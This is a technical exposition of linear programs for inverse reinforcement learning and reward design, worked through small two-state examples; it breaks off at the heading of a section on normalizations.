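# Linear programs that construct a Markov reward making chosen policies optimal

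## Policies, rewards and why the constraints are linear

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from a numerical signal, the reward. The usual problem is to find behaviour that collects as much of a given reward as possible. The reverse problem is to find a reward that makes a given behaviour the best. When the environment has finitely many states and actions, and we know how it works, linear programming either finds such a reward or proves that none exists. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function subject to linear equalities and inequalities. The reverse problem is linear because only the reward varies. The behaviour is held fixed, so it doesn't matter that changing what the agent does in one state would change how often it visits all the others.

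### States, actions and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has finite sets of states and actions, a start state s0, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward, and transition probabilities P(s' | s, a) of moving from state s to state s' after action a. At each step the agent takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A Markov decision process without its reward is called an environment.

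Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, apply the same restriction to the reward. A Markov reward may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but on nothing earlier. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that replacing such a reward with its average over the possible next states doesn't change which policies are optimal, so a table R(s, a) with one number per state-action pair is general enough.

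A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a randomized policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. Policies could also depend on the whole history, but this brings no benefit in a finite discounted process, because there is always a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state.

The state value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards it earns starting from s, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10. The action value Q(s, a) is what the agent earns by taking action a once in s and following the policy afterwards. For a deterministic policy π the two fit together through the Bellman equations, which Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, derive directly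 from the definitions:

```
Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × [sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) V(s')]
V(s)    = Q(s, π(s))
```

"Optimal" has two meanings. Abel and colleagues judge a policy by its start-state value, V(s0), so an optimal policy can still choose poor actions in states it never reaches. Grand-Clément reserves "uniformly optimal" for policies that are best from every starting state. Unless stated otherwise, "optimal" below refers to the start-state value.

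### Two small environments

Both examples have two states, s0 and s1, start in s0, and use γ = 0.9.

In Example A, the state alternates between s0 and s1 whatever the agent does. Each state has two actions, a1 and a2, which affect only the reward. This gives four deterministic policies, each labelled with two digits. For example, policy 12 takes a1 in s0 and a2 in s1. Abel and colleagues label the policies of their two-state environments the same way.

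In Example B, the actions are "stay", which keeps the agent where it is, and "move", which takes it to the other state. The reward depends only on the state and is x for each step in s0 and y for each step in s1. The target policy is to move from s0 and stay in s1.

### Counting visits

The occupancy measure ρ of a policy records, for each state-action pair, the expected discounted number of visits:

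```
ρ(s, a) = sum over t of γ^t × Pr(state s and action a at step t)
```

In Example A the agent is in s0 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so its discounted count for s0 is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.263. For s1 the count is 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.737. The two add up to 10 because the total discounted number of steps is always 1/(1 − γ).

To get from visits to value, take the expected reward at step t, which is the sum over all pairs of the probability of being at that pair times R(s, a). Multiply by γ^t, add up over t, and collect everything that multiplies the same R(s, a). What multiplies it is exactly ρ(s, a). So

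```
V(s0) = sum over (s, a) of ρ(s, a) R(s, a) = R · ρ
```

The start-state value is the dot product of two lists of numbers, one of which depends only on the environment and the policy, while the other is the reward. In Example A a deterministic policy is therefore worth 5.263 R(s0, its action) + 4.737 R(s1, its action). For Example B the counts and values are:

| Action in s0, action in s1 | Visits to s0 | Visits to s1 | Start-state value |
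|---|---|---|---|
| move, stay (target) | 1 | 9 | x + 9y |
| stay, stay | 10 | 0 | 10x |
| stay, move | 10 | 0 | 10x |
| move, move | 5.263 | 4.737 | 5.263x + 4.737y |

Policy A beats policy B exactly when R · (ρ_A − ρ_B) > 0. Anyone who knows the environment can calculate ρ_A − ρ_B, which is a fixed list of numbers, so this is one linear inequality in the unknown reward R. In Example A, policy 11 beats policy 12 when 4.737 [R(s1, a1) − R(s1, a2)] > 0. In Example B, the target beats staying in s0 forever when x + 9y > 10x, which simplifies to y > x.

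The same values are nothing like linear in the policy. Suppose that in Example B the agent moves out of s0 with probability p and out of s1 with probability q. Solving the Bellman equations gives

```
V(s0) = [(10 + 90q) x + 90p y] / (1 + 9p + 9q)
```

For fixed p and q, this is a sum of x and y weighted by the visits to s0 and s1. If x and y are fixed instead, it is a ratio of expressions in p and q. Grand-Clément gives an example in which mixing two optimal policies equally in each state produces a policy strictly worse than either. Searching for a policy therefore looks harder than searching for a reward.

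Papers scale the occupancy measure differently. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Li, 2026) uses the raw counts, as above. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) multiplies them by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to 1, which turns 5.263 and 4.737 into 0.526 and 0.474. Rescaling does not change the ranking of policies, but it does change the size of the gaps between them, so a difference of 1 in start-state value becomes 0.1 in the second convention.

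### The linear program for a known reward

Finding an optimal policy for a given reward is itself a linear program, and the inverse problem borrows most of its parts. According to Grand-Clément, d'Epenoux introduced it for discounted processes in 1960, in both of the forms below. The first has one variable v(s) per state:

```
minimize    v(s0)
subject to  v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ × [sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) v(s')]
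            for every state s and action a
```

The constraints are the Bellman inequalities. Any v that satisfies them is at least as large as the optimal value in every state. If we apply the inequality repeatedly while following any policy, the right-hand side becomes the rewards that policy collects plus a remainder that discounting shrinks to zero. The optimal values also satisfy the inequalities, so the smallest possible v(s0) is the optimal start-state value.

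In Example B with x = 0 and y = 1, one constraint for s1 is v(s1) ≥ 1 + 0.9 v(s1), so v(s1) ≥ 10. The constraint for moving from s0 then gives v(s0) ≥ 0.9 × 10 = 9. The other two constraints hold at v(s1) = 10 and v(s0) = 9, so the optimum is 9, which matches x + 9y in the table.

Minimizing v(s0) alone always gives the right value, but as Grand-Clément points out, the solution need not lead to an optimal policy. In Example B with x = 1 and y = 0, the best plan is to stay in s0, which is worth 10. However, the minimization allows any v(s1) from 9 to 10, because raising it within that range doesn't raise v(s0). At v(s1) = 10, the two actions look equally good in both states, and breaking both ties the wrong way gives "move, then stay", which is worth 1. Minimizing the sum of v over all states avoids this problem because its only solution is the true optimal values. At those values, 10 and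 9, neither state has a tie.

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the dual variables are the occupancies:

```
maximize    R · ρ
subject to  [sum over a of ρ(s', a)] = start(s') + γ × [sum over (s, a) of P(s' | s, a) ρ(s, a)]
            for every state s', and every ρ(s, a) ≥ 0
```

where start(s') is 1 for s0 and 0 for every other state. Liu and Li call the equalities flow conservation. The discounted visits to a state must equal the visits that begin there plus the discounted visits that arrive from elsewhere. For the target policy in Example B, the 9 visits to s1 equal 0.9 × (1 + 9): one visit to s0 ends in a move to s1, and each of the nine visits to s1 leads to s1 again.

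The solutions of these constraints are exactly the occupancy measures that some policy produces. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy. If a policy never visits some state, its choice there has no effect on ρ, so different policies can have the same occupancy measure. The second and third rows of the table for Example B show two such policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is therefore slightly too strong in describing a bijection between stationary policies (those that depend only on the current state) and feasible occupancies.

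The feasible set is a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. In Example A it is a rectangle with sides 5.263 and 4.737, with one corner for each of the four policies. In Example B it is a triangle, because two of the four policies have the same occupancy measure. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner, which is another reason a deterministic policy is enough.

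The optimal values of the two programs are equal, a fact called strong duality. For this pair one can write the gap out in full. If v is any list of state values and ρ is any occupancy measure, multiplying the flow equalities by v and rearranging gives

```
v(s0) − R · ρ = sum over (s, a) of ρ(s, a) × slack(s, a)

slack(s, a) = v(s) − R(s, a) − γ × [sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) v(s')]
```

If v satisfies the Bellman inequalities, no slack is negative, so R · ρ cannot exceed v(s0). R · ρ equals v(s0) only when the slack is zero at every pair the policy visits. In Example B with x = 0, y = 1 and v = (9, 10), the target policy has zero slack at both of its pairs and earns 9. Staying in s0 has slack 9 − 0 − 8.1 = 0.9. An agent that stays there forever has a total discounted visit count of 10, so it earns 9 − 10 × 0.9 = 0.

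### Turning the question around

In the forward problem, R is given and the policy is unknown. In the inverse problem, we fix a policy, compute its ρ, and look for an R that makes the policy optimal. Kim and colleagues use duality to state that a policy is optimal under R exactly when some v satisfies the Bellman inequalities and v(s0) = R · ρ (up to their factor of 1 − γ).

R and v are now both unknown, but the condition is still linear because no two unknowns are multiplied together. R and v appear in separate terms in the Bellman inequalities, and in the equality R is multiplied by ρ, whose entries are known. If the transition probabilities were also unknown, the term P(s' | s, a) v(s') would be a product of two unknowns, and the problem would no longer be a linear program.

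The formulation also keeps the linear program small. Comparing the policy directly with every other deterministic policy takes one inequality for each. Abel and colleagues use a textbook grid world of 4 by 3 cells, with one wall and two cells where the episode ends. The remaining nine cells have four possible directions each, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies, but only 36 Bellman inequalities for those nine cells.

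Two kinds of user ask the inverse question. One is an observer, who watches somebody act and wants to infer their goal. For this purpose, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterized all the rewards that make a given policy optimal (its feasible reward set) and gave a linear program for picking one. They wanted to teach machines skills from an expert's example and to work out what reward a natural system is optimizing. Real demonstrators are often suboptimal, but the constraints can allow for this and remain linear. Kim and colleagues assume that each demonstrator falls short of the optimum by at most a declared amount ε, and replace the equality with v(s0) − R · ρ ≤ ε.

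The other user is a designer, who knows what the agent should do and needs a reward that will make the agent do it. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent who maximizes whatever reward Alice gives him. Alice's problem is to find a reward that realizes a given task in a given environment. The task can be a single policy or a set of acceptable ones.

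The observer and Alice need different inequalities. The observer can require only that the person's behavior be at least as good as every alternative, since the person may well be indifferent between what they did and something else. Alice needs her policy to be strictly better than every alternative, because Bob may settle on another policy if he is indifferent between the two. The observer also has reason to care which of the many rewards that fit the behavior is the true one. Alice has no true reward to recover, so she can use any reward that makes her policy strictly best.

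Much practical reward design doesn't use these inequalities. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) formulates the designer's problem as a search over candidate rewards, in which a learning procedure trains a policy under each candidate and the designer scores the result. Eureka, a 2024 system, uses a language model to write candidate rewards as code and revise them after each round of training. Such a search doesn't need a table of transition probabilities, and it accounts for how the agent actually learns. But it requires a training run for every candidate, and a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable reward exists. The linear programs can prove that, but they need the full table. Their results also depend on Bob finding the optimum, since Abel and colleagues explicitly set his learning process aside.

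## Characterizations: which rewards make one given policy optimal

Ng and Russell's paper implicitly introduced the feasible reward set, but according to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), until 2021 nobody had analysed how much data it takes to estimate the set. The set has three standard descriptions: a system of inequalities in the reward alone, a formula that generates every reward in the set, and a pair of conditions from linear programming duality.

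All three descriptions are exact, meaning that a reward satisfies the conditions if and only if it makes the policy optimal. A linear program built from them finds such a reward whenever one exists among the rewards it searches, so if it finds nothing, none of those rewards makes the policy optimal. This assumes that we know the policy and the transition probabilities exactly.

### Ng and Russell's inequalities for state-only rewards

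Ng and Russell started with rewards that depend only on the state, so R is a list of n numbers, one per state. Row s of the n × n table P_π holds the probabilities of the next state when the agent follows the policy π in state s. P_a is the same table for an agent that takes action a in every state, and V is the list of state values of π.

The derivation starts from Bellman optimality. A policy is optimal from every state exactly when no single change of action improves on it:

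```
V(s) ≥ R(s) + γ × [sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) V(s')]   for every s and a
```

If this fails for some s and a, the agent does better by switching to a in s, so π isn't optimal. If it holds everywhere, V satisfies the Bellman inequalities, so no policy can earn more than V from any state.

The left-hand side is itself R(s) plus γ times the expected next value under π. R(s) appears on both sides because the reward doesn't depend on the action. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows, this leaves a comparison of expected next values only:

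```
P_π V ≥ P_a V   for every a
```

The next step is to write V in terms of R. The Bellman equation for π is V = R + γ P_π V, so (I − γP_π) V = R, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix I − γP_π always has an inverse, namely the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which converges because γ is below 1. The entry of this inverse in row s and column s' is the expected discounted number of visits to s' by an agent that starts in s. Substituting V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R gives Ng and Russell's theorem:

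```
(P_π − P_a) (I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0   for every action a
```

Everything to the left of R is known, so these inequalities are linear in R. Comparing an action with itself gives 0 ≥ 0, which leaves n(k − 1) inequalities for n states and k actions. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) states the theorem for a policy that takes action a1 in every state. This loses no generality, because we can renumber the actions separately in each state.

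Take Example B, where the target policy moves from s0 and stays in s1. Under the target, the next state is always s1, so

```
P_π = | 0  1 |        (I − 0.9 P_π)^(-1) = | 1   9 |
      | 0  1 |                             | 0  10 |
```

Multiplying the second matrix by the rewards x and y gives V(s0) = x + 9y and V(s1) = 10y. In s0 the alternative is to stay, which leads to s0 instead of s1, so the condition is V(s1) ≥ V(s0), or 10y ≥ x + 9y, which simplifies to y ≥ x. In s1 the alternative is to move, which also leads to s0 instead of s1, so the condition is the same. The feasible set is a half-plane.

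Alice, the designer, needs every inequality to be strict whenever a differs from π(s), which makes π the only policy that is optimal from every state. Suppose another policy takes an action a ≠ π(s) in some state s. Its value in s is at most the value of taking a and then acting optimally, which is less than V(s) by the strict inequality. Conversely, if one of these inequalities holds with equality, the agent can switch to that action without losing value, so there is a second optimal policy. In Example B the strict condition is y > x.

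Sometimes no state-only reward satisfies the strict inequalities. Suppose the policy in Example B is to stay in each state. Then V(s0) = 10x and V(s1) = 10y. Staying is optimal in s0 only if x ≥ y and in s1 only if y ≥ x, so x = y, which makes every policy optimal.

Komanduru and Honorio describe the general case geometrically. In each inequality, a vector of coefficients multiplies R. For "stay, stay" the vectors are (10, −10) and (−10, 10). R defines a plane through the origin, and the policy is strictly optimal when all the vectors lie strictly on the positive side of that plane. Such a plane exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the vectors, which is the smallest flat-sided shape containing them. For "stay, stay" the origin is the midpoint of the two vectors, so no such plane exists. For the original target both vectors are (−1, 1), and any reward with y > x works.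 Komanduru and Honorio also list a case in which no nonzero reward makes the policy even weakly optimal, but this can't happen, because any constant reward satisfies every inequality with equality.

They also assume that none of the vectors is zero. Example A violates this assumption because both actions lead to the same next state. All the coefficients are then zero, and no state-only reward can distinguish between the four policies. To make one of them strictly best, the reward has to depend on the action.

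### The explicit form for state-action rewards

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, give a formula for the whole feasible set when the reward may depend on both state and action:

```
R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × [sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) V(s')] − ζ(s, a)

with ζ(s, a) ≥ 0, and ζ(s, a) = 0 if the policy takes a in s
```

V can be any list of state values, and ζ is a penalty on actions that the policy never takes. The feasible rewards are exactly those given by some choice of V and ζ.

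To prove one direction, we rearrange the Bellman equation for Q, so that R(s, a) equals Q(s, a) minus the discounted expected next value. If π is optimal from every state, then Q(s, a) equals V(s) for the actions π takes and is at most V(s) for the others. Let ζ(s, a) be the shortfall V(s) − Q(s, a). Substituting V(s) − ζ(s, a) for Q(s, a) gives the formula.

For the converse, we define R by the formula, using any V and any allowed ζ. The penalty ζ is zero on the actions that π takes, so there the formula is the Bellman equation for π. That equation has only one solution, so V gives the state values of π. The action values are then V(s) − ζ(s, a), which never exceed V(s), so π is optimal.

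*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) extends the formula to tasks that last a fixed number of steps. In these tasks, the values, penalties and rewards may change from step to step, there is no discounting, and the value after the last step is zero. At least one version of the paper wrongly prints the next-value term with a plus sign. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) restates the same lemma with the correct minus sign.

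The sign matters, as Example B shows when V(s0) = 10, V(s1) = 0 and there are no penalties. With the minus sign, the reward is 10 for moving from s0, 10 − 9 = 1 for staying in s0, 0 for staying in s1, and −9 for moving from s1. The target policy and every alternative then have a value of exactly 10 from s0. With a plus sign, staying in s0 would give a reward of 19 per step and a value of 190, compared with 10 for the target policy.

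The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere and a penalty of 1 on every action the policy doesn't take. The reward is then 0 for the policy's own actions and −1 for all others, an example that Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, give in a footnote. The policy earns 0, and any policy that ever takes another action earns less. In Example A, if Alice wants policy 12, this reward gives the following values:

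| Policy | Start-state value |
|---|---|
| 12 (target) | 0 |
| 11 | −4.737 |
| 22 | −5.263 |
| 21 | −10 |

The same construction works for every deterministic policy in every finite environment. So if Alice wants one such policy and can reward actions directly, she can write down a suitable reward without a linear program or the transition probabilities. Whether a suitable reward exists is an interesting question only when the reward must take a restricted form, such as depending on the state alone, or when several policies must be treated alike.

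This reward is hardly more informative than the policy itself. Not every reward in the feasible set fits Ng and Russell's view, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In Example B, the state-only reward x = 0, y = 1 and the reward of 0 and −1 both make the target policy uniquely optimal. Suppose we swap the effects of the two actions in s0, so that "stay" leads to s1 and "move" keeps the agent in s0. Under the state-only reward, the best action in s0 becomes "stay". Under the reward of 0 and −1, it is still "move", and the agent never reaches s1. Metelli and colleagues (2021) point out that watching an expert take an action shows that the action is optimal but not how much worse the others are. To guarantee that a recovered reward transfers, they have to assume that every reward feasible in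 the first environment is also feasible in the second.

Adding V(s) − γ × [expected next value] to any reward adds exactly V(s0) to the start-state value of every policy, because each later value is added once and subtracted once. So the ranking of policies doesn't change. Adding such a term is called reward shaping.

For a deterministic policy, the formula has n state values and n(k − 1) penalties, for a total of nk numbers, the same as the number of entries in the reward table. Each feasible reward corresponds to exactly one choice of these numbers. The feasible set therefore has the same dimension as the space of rewards, and the only restriction is that the penalties can't be negative.

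Ng and Russell's inequalities are the special case in which the reward depends only on the state. Metelli and colleagues (2023) describe the state-only feasible set as the part of the full set where R(s, a) is the same for every action in a state. Under this restriction, each penalty in the formula equals γ times the expected next value under the policy's own action minus that under a. Requiring non-negative penalties then means requiring P_π V ≥ P_a V. In Example B, both penalties equal 0.9(y − x).

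According to the 2021 paper, the policy is the unique optimum when the penalties are strictly positive on all unused actions, and Lindner and colleagues repeat this for tasks of fixed length. The result holds for deterministic policies but not for randomized ones. If a policy mixes two actions in some state, both have zero penalty and the same action value, so always taking one of them does equally well. The formula depends only on which actions the policy takes, not on their probabilities.

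### The duality form

The explicit form requires optimality from every state. To require it only from the start state, one can use the pair of linear programs from the previous section. In Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, the feasible set consists of all rewards under which the expert's occupancy measure solves the dual program. Their optimality conditions, written for a known environment, are

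```
find        R and v
subject to  v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ × [sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) v(s')]   for every s and a
            v(s0) = R · ρ
```

where ρ is the occupancy measure of the given policy. The equality says that the duality gap is zero. No condition on ρ is necessary, since it comes from an actual policy and so satisfies flow conservation already.

By the gap formula from the previous section, these conditions hold only if the slack is zero at every pair the policy visits, a property known as complementary slackness. Since the slack is v(s) − R(s, a) − γ × [expected next value], solving for R gives Metelli and colleagues' formula again, with the slack as the penalty ζ. The one difference is that the penalty now has to be zero only at pairs the policy visits from s0, so even the policy's own actions may carry a penalty in states it never reaches.

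For Example B with state-only rewards, the equality sets v(s0) = x + 9y. The two Bellman inequalities for the target's actions then imply v(s1) = 10y, and the other two reduce to y ≥ x, as before.

This program has n more unknowns than Ng and Russell's form but avoids the matrix inverse. The extra unknowns, v, are a certificate of optimality. Anyone who has R, v and ρ can confirm that the policy is optimal by checking the inequalities one at a time, without solving anything.

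Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, prove that the duality form also holds for continuous states and actions. They assume that the sets of states and actions are compact (closed and bounded, such as an interval with its endpoints) and that the costs and transition probabilities change smoothly enough. They minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, so their signs are opposite to those here. The policy may be randomized or depend on the whole history, since it enters only through its occupancy measure. For finite environments and policies that depend only on the current state, they note that their set agrees with the one Metelli and colleagues study.

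Kamoutsi and colleagues also work out what happens if the conditions hold only approximately. If the gap may be as large as ε and each Bellman inequality may fail by up to ε, raising every v(s) by ε/(1 − γ) makes the inequalities hold but adds the same amount to the gap. The policy's value is then within ε + ε/(1 − γ) (11ε at γ = 0.9) of the optimal start-state value. They prove the converse too: whenever the policy is that close to optimal, some v satisfies the relaxed conditions. A small numerical error in the constraints can therefore become a larger error in value, especially when γ is close to 1.

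### Optimality from the start state and from every state

A reward that makes a policy optimal from every state also makes it optimal from the start state, but not the other way round. Example B with state-only rewards shows how far apart the two conditions can be:

| Action in s0, action in s1 | Optimal from every state when | Optimal from s0 when |
|---|---|---|
| move, stay | y ≥ x | y ≥ x |
| stay, stay | x = y | x ≥ y |
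| stay, move | x ≥ y | x ≥ y |
| move, move | x = y | x = y |

The conditions differ only for "stay, stay". An agent with that policy never reaches s1, but the every-state condition still requires its choice there to be optimal. The policy's feasible rewards form a half-plane under the start-state condition and a line under the every-state condition. For tasks of fixed length, Lazzati and colleagues prove that the start-state set always contains the every-state set, and that the two are equal when the policy visits every state at every step. In the discounted setting, the two conditions are equivalent if every state has a positive probability of being the start state.

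Ng and Russell's inequalities for the visited states can all hold even when the policy is not optimal from the start state, so dropping the inequalities for unvisited states does not give the start-state condition. In Example B, let the reward be 1 for staying in s0, 5 for staying in s1, and 0 for either move. The policy "stay, move" is worth 10 from s0, the only state it visits. Moving to s1 once and then following the policy leads straight back to s0 and is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the inequality for s0 holds. But moving to s1 and staying there is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, so the policy is not optimal from s0.

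Under the correct test, as Lazzati and colleagues state it, the policy's action in each state it visits must be at least as good as every other action, however we change the policy in the states it doesn't visit. Checking all these changes one by one would be slow. The duality form covers them automatically, because the Bellman inequalities force v to be at least the optimal value in every state. In the example, these inequalities require v(s1) ≥ 50 and therefore v(s0) ≥ 45, but R · ρ is only 10, so the program correctly rejects the reward.

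Which condition is appropriate depends on what the reward is for. Lazzati and colleagues argue that if we only want to train an agent to do as well as possible from where it starts, we don't need to demand optimality in states it never reaches. An observer with a fixed set of recordings also can't see what the demonstrator would do in those states. But Alice may want the stronger condition if Bob might start somewhere else or be knocked off course. The reward of 0 and −1 already meets it, because it penalizes wrong actions in every state.

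Under the start-state condition, two policies with the same occupancy measure have equal value from s0 under every reward. For uniqueness, Alice can therefore require only that every optimal policy have the same occupancy measure as her target. Strictly positive penalties on the unused actions in visited states are enough to ensure this.

### The feasible set as a normal cone

Under the start-state condition, a reward R is feasible when R · (ρ − ρ') ≥ 0 for every other policy, where ρ is the given policy's occupancy measure and ρ' is the other policy's. The set of all such R is the normal cone of the occupancy polytope at ρ. Kim and colleagues (2026) define the feasible set as this cone with a normalization that requires the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

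We can think of a reward R as a direction. If we slide a plane perpendicular to R across the polytope in the direction of R, the last points it touches are the optimal occupancy measures. The normal cone at ρ contains every direction for which ρ is one of those last points.

In Example A the polytope is a rectangle. Let the horizontal axis count visits to s0 in which the agent takes a1, from 0 to 5.263, and the vertical axis count visits to s1 in which it takes a1, from 0 to 4.737. Only two features of the reward affect the ranking of policies:

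```
g0 = R(s0, a1) − R(s0, a2)
g1 = R(s1, a1) − R(s1, a2)
```

Policy 11 is the top right corner and is optimal when g0 ≥ 0 and g1 ≥ 0. Policy 12 is the bottom right corner and is optimal when g0 ≥ 0 and g1 ≤ 0. The other two policies are optimal in the other two quadrants, so the four cones cover the plane and overlap only along their edges. The reward table has four entries, and the two dimensions not shown here are the shaping terms, which change the values of all policies by the same amount.

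Take a policy that always chooses a1 in s0 but flips a coin in s1. Its occupancy measure is the midpoint of the right-hand edge. The policy is optimal only if g0 ≥ 0 and g1 = 0, so its normal cone is a half-line instead of a quadrant. If the agent flips a coin in both states, the occupancy measure lies in the middle of the rectangle, and the policy is optimal only if g0 = g1 = 0. In general, when a linear function reaches its maximum at a point that isn't a corner, it takes the same value on the whole edge or face around that point. So no Markov reward can make a policy the only optimal one if the policy randomizes in a state that it visits.

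Rewards strictly inside a corner's normal cone make that corner the only optimal occupancy measure, and rewards on the cone's boundary make it tie with others. In Example A, policy 11 is strictly best when g0 and g1 are both positive.

Because the feasible rewards form a convex cone, multiplying one by a positive number or adding two together gives another feasible reward. An observer who can't decide between two rewards that explain the same behavior can therefore use their average, which also explains it.

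These characterizations are exact for an agent who maximizes expected discounted reward, an objective that is linear in the occupancy measure. For other agents, they can exclude the true reward. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) studies agents who maximize a concave function of the occupancy measure, such as people who trade reward against mental effort. In its example, a ship's captain can sail to ports worth 10, 5 or 1 through waters where some locations carry a penalty of 100. The best route leads to the port worth 10, but the captain is tired and expects to make mistakes, so he takes a safer path to the port worth 5. According to the standard theory, only the direct route to the best port is optimal under the true reward. The true reward therefore lies outside the feasible set computed from the captain's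 behavior, however much data is collected.

### Several policies at once

Suppose Alice wants two or more given policies to be optimal under the same reward. Each policy has its own feasible set of rewards, and the rewards that work for all the policies are those in the intersection of these sets. Since linear constraints define each set, Alice can represent the intersection by putting all the constraints into one program.

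The program doesn't need a separate v for each policy. Kim and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that a single v is enough, and with no allowance for suboptimality their result becomes

```
find        R and v
subject to  v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ × [sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) v(s')]   for every s and a
            v(s0) = R · ρ_1,   v(s0) = R · ρ_2,   …,   v(s0) = R · ρ_K
```

A single v works because all K policies must reach the same optimal start-state value, and the optimal state values satisfy every constraint at once. Each additional policy adds one equality. Other information can also be added as constraints if it is linear in the reward. Kim and colleagues (2024) add human judgments about which of two recorded sequences of behavior is better, writing each judgment as an inequality between the rewards collected along the two sequences.

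In Example A, suppose the given policies are 11 and 12, which both take a1 in s0 but differ in s1. Policy 11 requires g0 ≥ 0 and g1 ≥ 0, while policy 12 requires g0 ≥ 0 and g1 ≤ 0. The intersection is g0 ≥ 0 and g1 = 0, the same half-line as for the policy that flips a coin in s1. The two sets match because a linear function is largest at two points exactly when it is largest at their midpoint.

The constraints make the given policies optimal but allow other policies to be optimal too. At g0 = g1 = 0, which is on the half-line, policies 21 and 22 are also optimal. Kim and colleagues note that a constant reward satisfies the constraints for any collection of policies, and that a solver may return it, depending on the objective and on how the solver breaks ties. To rule out 21 and 22, Alice has to require that they do strictly worse, which in this example means g0 > 0.

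## Zero rewards, margins and the choice of one reward

The previous section's inequalities define a set of feasible rewards, but Alice must give Bob a single reward, and an observer usually wants only one too. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call having many feasible rewards a key issue and suggest "natural heuristics" for choosing one that distinguishes the given policy from others. Other researchers have since suggested different rules. These rules can select different rewards for the same policy, and some allow a reward under which another policy does equally well.

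### Degenerate rewards

As noted in the previous section, a constant reward is feasible for every policy, because a reward of c at every step is worth c/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) gives the zero reward (c = 0) as the first problem with using the inequalities on their own.

The argument holds only if the agent collects rewards forever or for a fixed number of steps. If the agent can end an episode early and earns nothing afterwards, a positive constant favours policies that prolong the episode, and a negative constant favours those that shorten it.

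A reward that varies across state-action pairs can also make all policies tie. Adding a shaping term to the zero reward gives such a reward, like the previous section's reward of 10, 1, 0 and −9 in Example B.

Other rewards separate the given policy from only some of the alternatives. Kim and colleagues (2024) trace this to the slack in the Bellman inequalities. If the slack is zero at a state-action pair the policy never uses, an agent may be able to use that pair without lowering its return. For example, if the given policy is 11 in Example A and the reward is 1 for a1 in s0 and 0 for everything else, policy 11 does better than 21 and 22 but only as well as 12. This reward isn't constant, so excluding constant rewards doesn't rule it out.

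### Why the program needs a margin and a scale

Alice needs strict inequalities, and a linear program can't contain them. For example, "minimize y subject to y > 0" has no solution, because for every positive y there is a smaller positive one. Linear programs avoid this problem by including the boundary of every constraint, but that allows the ties Alice needs to rule out.

The usual remedy is to replace "greater than 0" with "at least m", where m is the margin. For state-only rewards, let gap(s, a) be the amount by which the expected next-state value under the policy's action in s exceeds that under another action a. This is the quantity in Ng and Russell's inequalities. Requiring every gap to be at least 1 excludes no policy, because multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies every gap by that number. If the smallest gap is 0.01, multiplying the reward by 100 raises it to 1.

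The number 1 has no meaning of its own, however, so one might prefer to make the margin as large as possible. Without a limit on the reward, that problem has no finite optimum, since doubling R doubles every gap. A normalization, which fixes the scale of R, solves this:

```
maximize    m
subject to  gap(s, a) ≥ m    for every s and every a other than π(s)
            −1 ≤ R(s) ≤ 1    for every s
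```

The zero reward satisfies the constraints with m = 0, so this program always has a solution. If the optimal m is positive, the reward that attains it makes Alice's policy the only one that is optimal from every state. If the optimal m is 0, no state-only reward does so. In Example B, the target's gaps are both y − x, and the optimum is m = 2 at x = −1, y = 1. For "stay, stay", which no state-only reward makes strictly optimal, the optimum is 0. The program for acceptable sets in the next section has the same kind of margin variable.

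Alice shouldn't fix both the margin and the scale in advance. If she demands gaps of at least 1 in Example B and also limits the reward's entries to between −0.4 and 0.4, the program has no solution, although the reward (−0.4, 0.4) makes her policy strictly optimal.

### Four normalizations

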